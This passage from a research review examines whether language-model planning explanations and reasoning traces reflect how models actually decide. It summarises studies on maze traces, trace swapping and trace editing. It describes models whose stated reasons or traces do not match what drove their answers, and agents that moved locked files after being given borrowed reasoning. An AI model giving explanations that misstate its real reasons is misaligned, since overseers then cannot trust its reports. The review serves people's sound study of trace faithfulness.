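The researchers suggest extending their work to plans and name VAL as a possible checker. VAL alone wouldn't be enough. In the blocks example, a vague explanation such as "clear a, then put it on b" could describe either the four-step or the six-step plan, and VAL would accept both. The checker would therefore have to compare the rebuilt actions with the original ones.

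### Do explanations change trust?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, and both its plans were correct. The other three were versions of a GPT-4o planner, and each gave one correct plan and one incorrect plan. One version gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let the user request a revision.

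Correctness had the largest effect on trust. After people learned whether the plans were right, their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 6.27 for the classical planner and 3.85 for the basic GPT-4o planner. Explanations made no significant difference to trust. With the option to revise, the average was 4.45, which was not a significant increase.

People judged an average of 1.76 of the two plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without them. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. People given explanations saw this before deciding whether to accept the plan, while those using the basic planner decided first. The gain may therefore come from being told the answer, and it's surprising that the score wasn't closer to 2.

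Unchanged trust is not necessarily a bad result. When half of a planner's plans are wrong, a good explanation should help people reject the bad ones, not make them trust the planner more. The revision option may have had the opposite effect, since people using it judged only 1.38 of the two plans correctly on average, but with 30 participants that drop could be due to chance.

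## Does a valid explanation show how the model reached its plan?

When a language model writes a plan itself, its explanation can be completely correct and still leave out what produced the plan. In the earlier example with two blocks, a checker could confirm that a block must be in the hand before it can be stacked, but it could not determine whether that rule influenced the model's choice. The same limit applies to the chains of states that Verma and colleagues checked with VAL, and to reasoning that an SMT solver checks step by step.

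*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a trace, the text a model writes before its answer. A trace is valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the problem and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It is faithful to the process if it reflects the information the model relied on. A faithful trace can be invalid, because a model can rely on a wrong step.

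They also propose testing faithfulness by changing a step in the trace. If the answer depends on that step, the answer should change predictably. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached it. Researchers can also intervene earlier, by training a model on traces whose meaning they know exactly and then destroying that meaning.

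### Training on search traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct route and a trace of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each step it closes the open cell with the lowest value of

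*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It then adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and stops when it closes the goal.

Take a small grid with the start at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 0) and a wall between them at (1, 0). The route has to go up, right, right and down. In the trace, each line gives an operation, a cell, *g* and *h*:

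```
create 0 0  c0 c2      close 0 0  c0 c2
create 0 1  c1 c3      close 0 1  c1 c3
create 1 1  c2 c2      close 1 1  c2 c2
create 2 1  c3 c1      close 2 1  c3 c1
create 2 0  c4 c0      close 2 0  c4 c0
```

The validator replays these operations on its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, closes a cell twice or never closes the goal. It also rejects malformed lines, and traces that lead to a different plan from the one the model gives. A separate test checks whether the plan itself reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

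The models used a version of the Qwen2.5-0.5B design with about 380 million parameters. They started from random weights, with no earlier training on language or mazes. One model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes, and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls.

The trace and the plan can each be valid or invalid. The shares of the four combinations below are calculated from the published percentages for the random-wall model on new grids of the same kind.

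| Trace | Plan | What it would look like in the small grid | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | The search above, then up, right, right, down | 45.6% |
| Invalid | Valid | The search enters the wall, but the same plan follows | 10.6% |
| Valid | Invalid | None, if a plan that departs from the search makes the trace invalid | 43.8%, with the row below |
| Invalid | Invalid | The search enters the wall, and so does the plan | |

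The researchers report some answers with a valid trace and an invalid plan. Their rule about mismatched plans should exclude these answers, so they may have judged only the search operations for that count.

Valmeekam and colleagues overstate the result for models trained on correct traces when they report a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. Averaged over five kinds of maze, the loop-free model gave valid plans for 43.4% of problems, error-free traces for 42.6%, and both for about 41.7%.

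The link between valid plans and valid traces weakens on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model was trained on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of its plans were valid, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On mazes whose A* traces were 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, the figures were 16.2% and 51.8%. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the trace produced the plan, because a hard maze could make both invalid.

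### Traces from unrelated mazes

To test whether the meaning of the traces mattered, the researchers trained more models on swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct route but got the A* trace of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of valid plans on 1,000 problems of each kind, with the share of those plans that came with a valid trace in brackets. That share was zero for every model trained on swapped traces.

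| Test mazes | Loop-free training, correct traces | Loop-free training, swapped | Random-wall training, correct traces | Random-wall training, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, Wilson's algorithm | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Loop-free, Kruskal's algorithm | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Loop-free, depth-first search | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
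| Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

The loop-free training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, so the first row tests the loop-free model on the kind of maze it was trained on. The last row does the same for the random-wall model. The models trained on swapped traces did better in nine of the ten comparisons. A loop-free model trained without traces solved only 10.0% of the first set, so writing a trace helped a great deal even when the trace described the wrong maze.

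Mixing the two kinds of trace gave worse results than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

They then continued training with GRPO reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions and ignoring the traces. On its own kind of maze, the random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its valid plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. With swapped traces, the loop-free model reached 99.5% without writing any valid traces. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't always make the traces less valid, but the models could improve without writing better ones.

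Trace length was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. For the loop-free model, the rank correlation between trace length and A*'s effort was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on grids with random walls. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no maze between start and goal, often writing until it ran out of space.

### Should anyone read a trace as reasoning?

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can help a model without having any meaning that a user can rely on. They accept that a trace may sometimes make sense to a reader, but suggest that this could be a coincidental result of the training text. In a 2026 position paper from the same group, Kambhampati and colleagues go further and urge researchers to stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely and need not be readable.

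In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues worry that, in practice, traces can create false trust. They describe an experiment by Palod and colleagues (2026) in which people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong answers when they saw a trace or a trace summary. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore advise checking the solution instead of reading the trace.

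One reply is that small models trained only on mazes may not represent large models, which are first trained on a huge amount of human text. The maze study has some evidence on this, which partly supports the critics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces written in English.

| Percentage of valid plans | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
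|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first search | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original model. But the model trained on solutions alone did at least as well on four of the five sets. The model trained on correct traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces on all five, so the meaning of the traces seemed to help in this case. The researchers also note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before.

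A second reply is that a trace can break the validator's rules and still contain useful computation, since one malformed line makes the whole trace invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares some authors with the maze study, provides good evidence for this. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every quantity a step uses.

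In one of their problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). A step that should add the glands to the ilea might add the manatees to the ilea instead. The total is the same, but the step is invalid because it uses the wrong quantity. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. Just over half of those traces had no errors in syntax or arithmetic, so a reader who didn't compare them with the problem could easily miss the fault.

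The researchers also trained models on traces in which the words and symbols of the opening sentences were randomly shuffled. With the first 30% of sentences shuffled, a model solved 74.9% of the longest problems in the training range, although none of its traces passed the checker. A model without traces solved 24.7%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 19.9%. Puduppully and colleagues therefore say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. They also say that they did not measure whether traces are faithful.

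The maze experiment has the same gap. Swapping traces during training shows that a model can learn to do well without meaningful traces, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them when it writes a route. To test that, the researchers would have to edit a trained model's trace and see whether the route changes.

### Editing the traces of larger models

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model play four-in-a-row, a board game on a 4 × 9 grid. They deleted parts of the model's trace and had it choose its move again. Removing only the paragraphs that announced the decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. They then also removed the discussion of a particular move and put some of it back.

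| Percentage of moves that changed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discussion of the chosen move removed | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| All discussion of the main alternative removed | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Chosen move: paragraphs on its immediate effects put back | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Chosen move: paragraphs looking further ahead also put back | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The traces clearly influenced the moves, but deleting the text that looked several turns ahead made almost no difference. An explanation that quoted this lookahead could therefore describe the game correctly and still give the wrong reason for the move. The lookahead may already have shaped the paragraphs on immediate effects, in which case deleting it afterwards would not remove its influence. A second analysis makes this less likely, because for every model the researchers analysed, a formula that scored only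 the position right after each move predicted the choices better than one that used the whole search.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, swapped whole reasoning traces in a task closer to ordinary planning. An agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, and must work out from its history which locks have changed. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B used its reasoning for the locked version, it never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When it was given its reasoning for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104.

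Filler of the same length didn't provide the same benefit as the model's own reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered here, unlike in the mazes. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the trace's conclusion about what to do more than the fact stated as the reason. When a lock had changed during the task, swapping traces still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

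*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of swaps, each pairing a prompt with most of a trace from a different decision. The agent's preferred action matched the borrowed trace in 68.9% of 396 cases.

An edit that leaves the plan unchanged is harder to interpret. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that sentences written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on decisions, partly because the model ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at the same point changed its plans more often. The lock edits changed only one move, but the edited statements may therefore have mattered more than that result suggests.

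A long trace may also help a model partly by letting it adapt its internal representations of unfamiliar terms, which doesn't require every sentence in the trace to be valid. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of QwQ-32B on obfuscated Blocksworld, where "attack" might mean "pick up". Over thousands of tokens, the model's representation of each strange word came to reflect what the action does. Inserting these later representations early in new traces raised accuracy by up to 10 points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller and random changes to the early layers also helped.

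### When the record is enough

If a classical planner made the plan, the language model had no part in choosing its steps. A user who asks why block c goes on the table needs the action rules, which are part of the planner's input, and a comparison with the alternative plan, which takes a second run of the planner. An explanation that is faithful to the rules and both plans answers the question, regardless of how the model produced the wording.

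This changes if the model also wrote the formal problem. In the wet-paint example, the record shows that the planner put c on the table because the task file allowed it. It can't show why the model left out the user's warning, because that happened before the planner started.

When the model made the plan, the record can still show facts about the plan, such as whether it works or what a step requires, but not why the model chose it. Suppose two delivery routes are both valid, and the model says it picked one because it avoids a toll road. Even if the map shows that the route has no toll, the model might have picked it because it came first in the prompt. Reversing the order of the routes and asking again would test this. The model's actual reason matters to anyone who expects it to avoid tolls on future routes. Checking the solution, as Kambhampati and colleagues advise, can't reveal that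 reason because both routes would pass.
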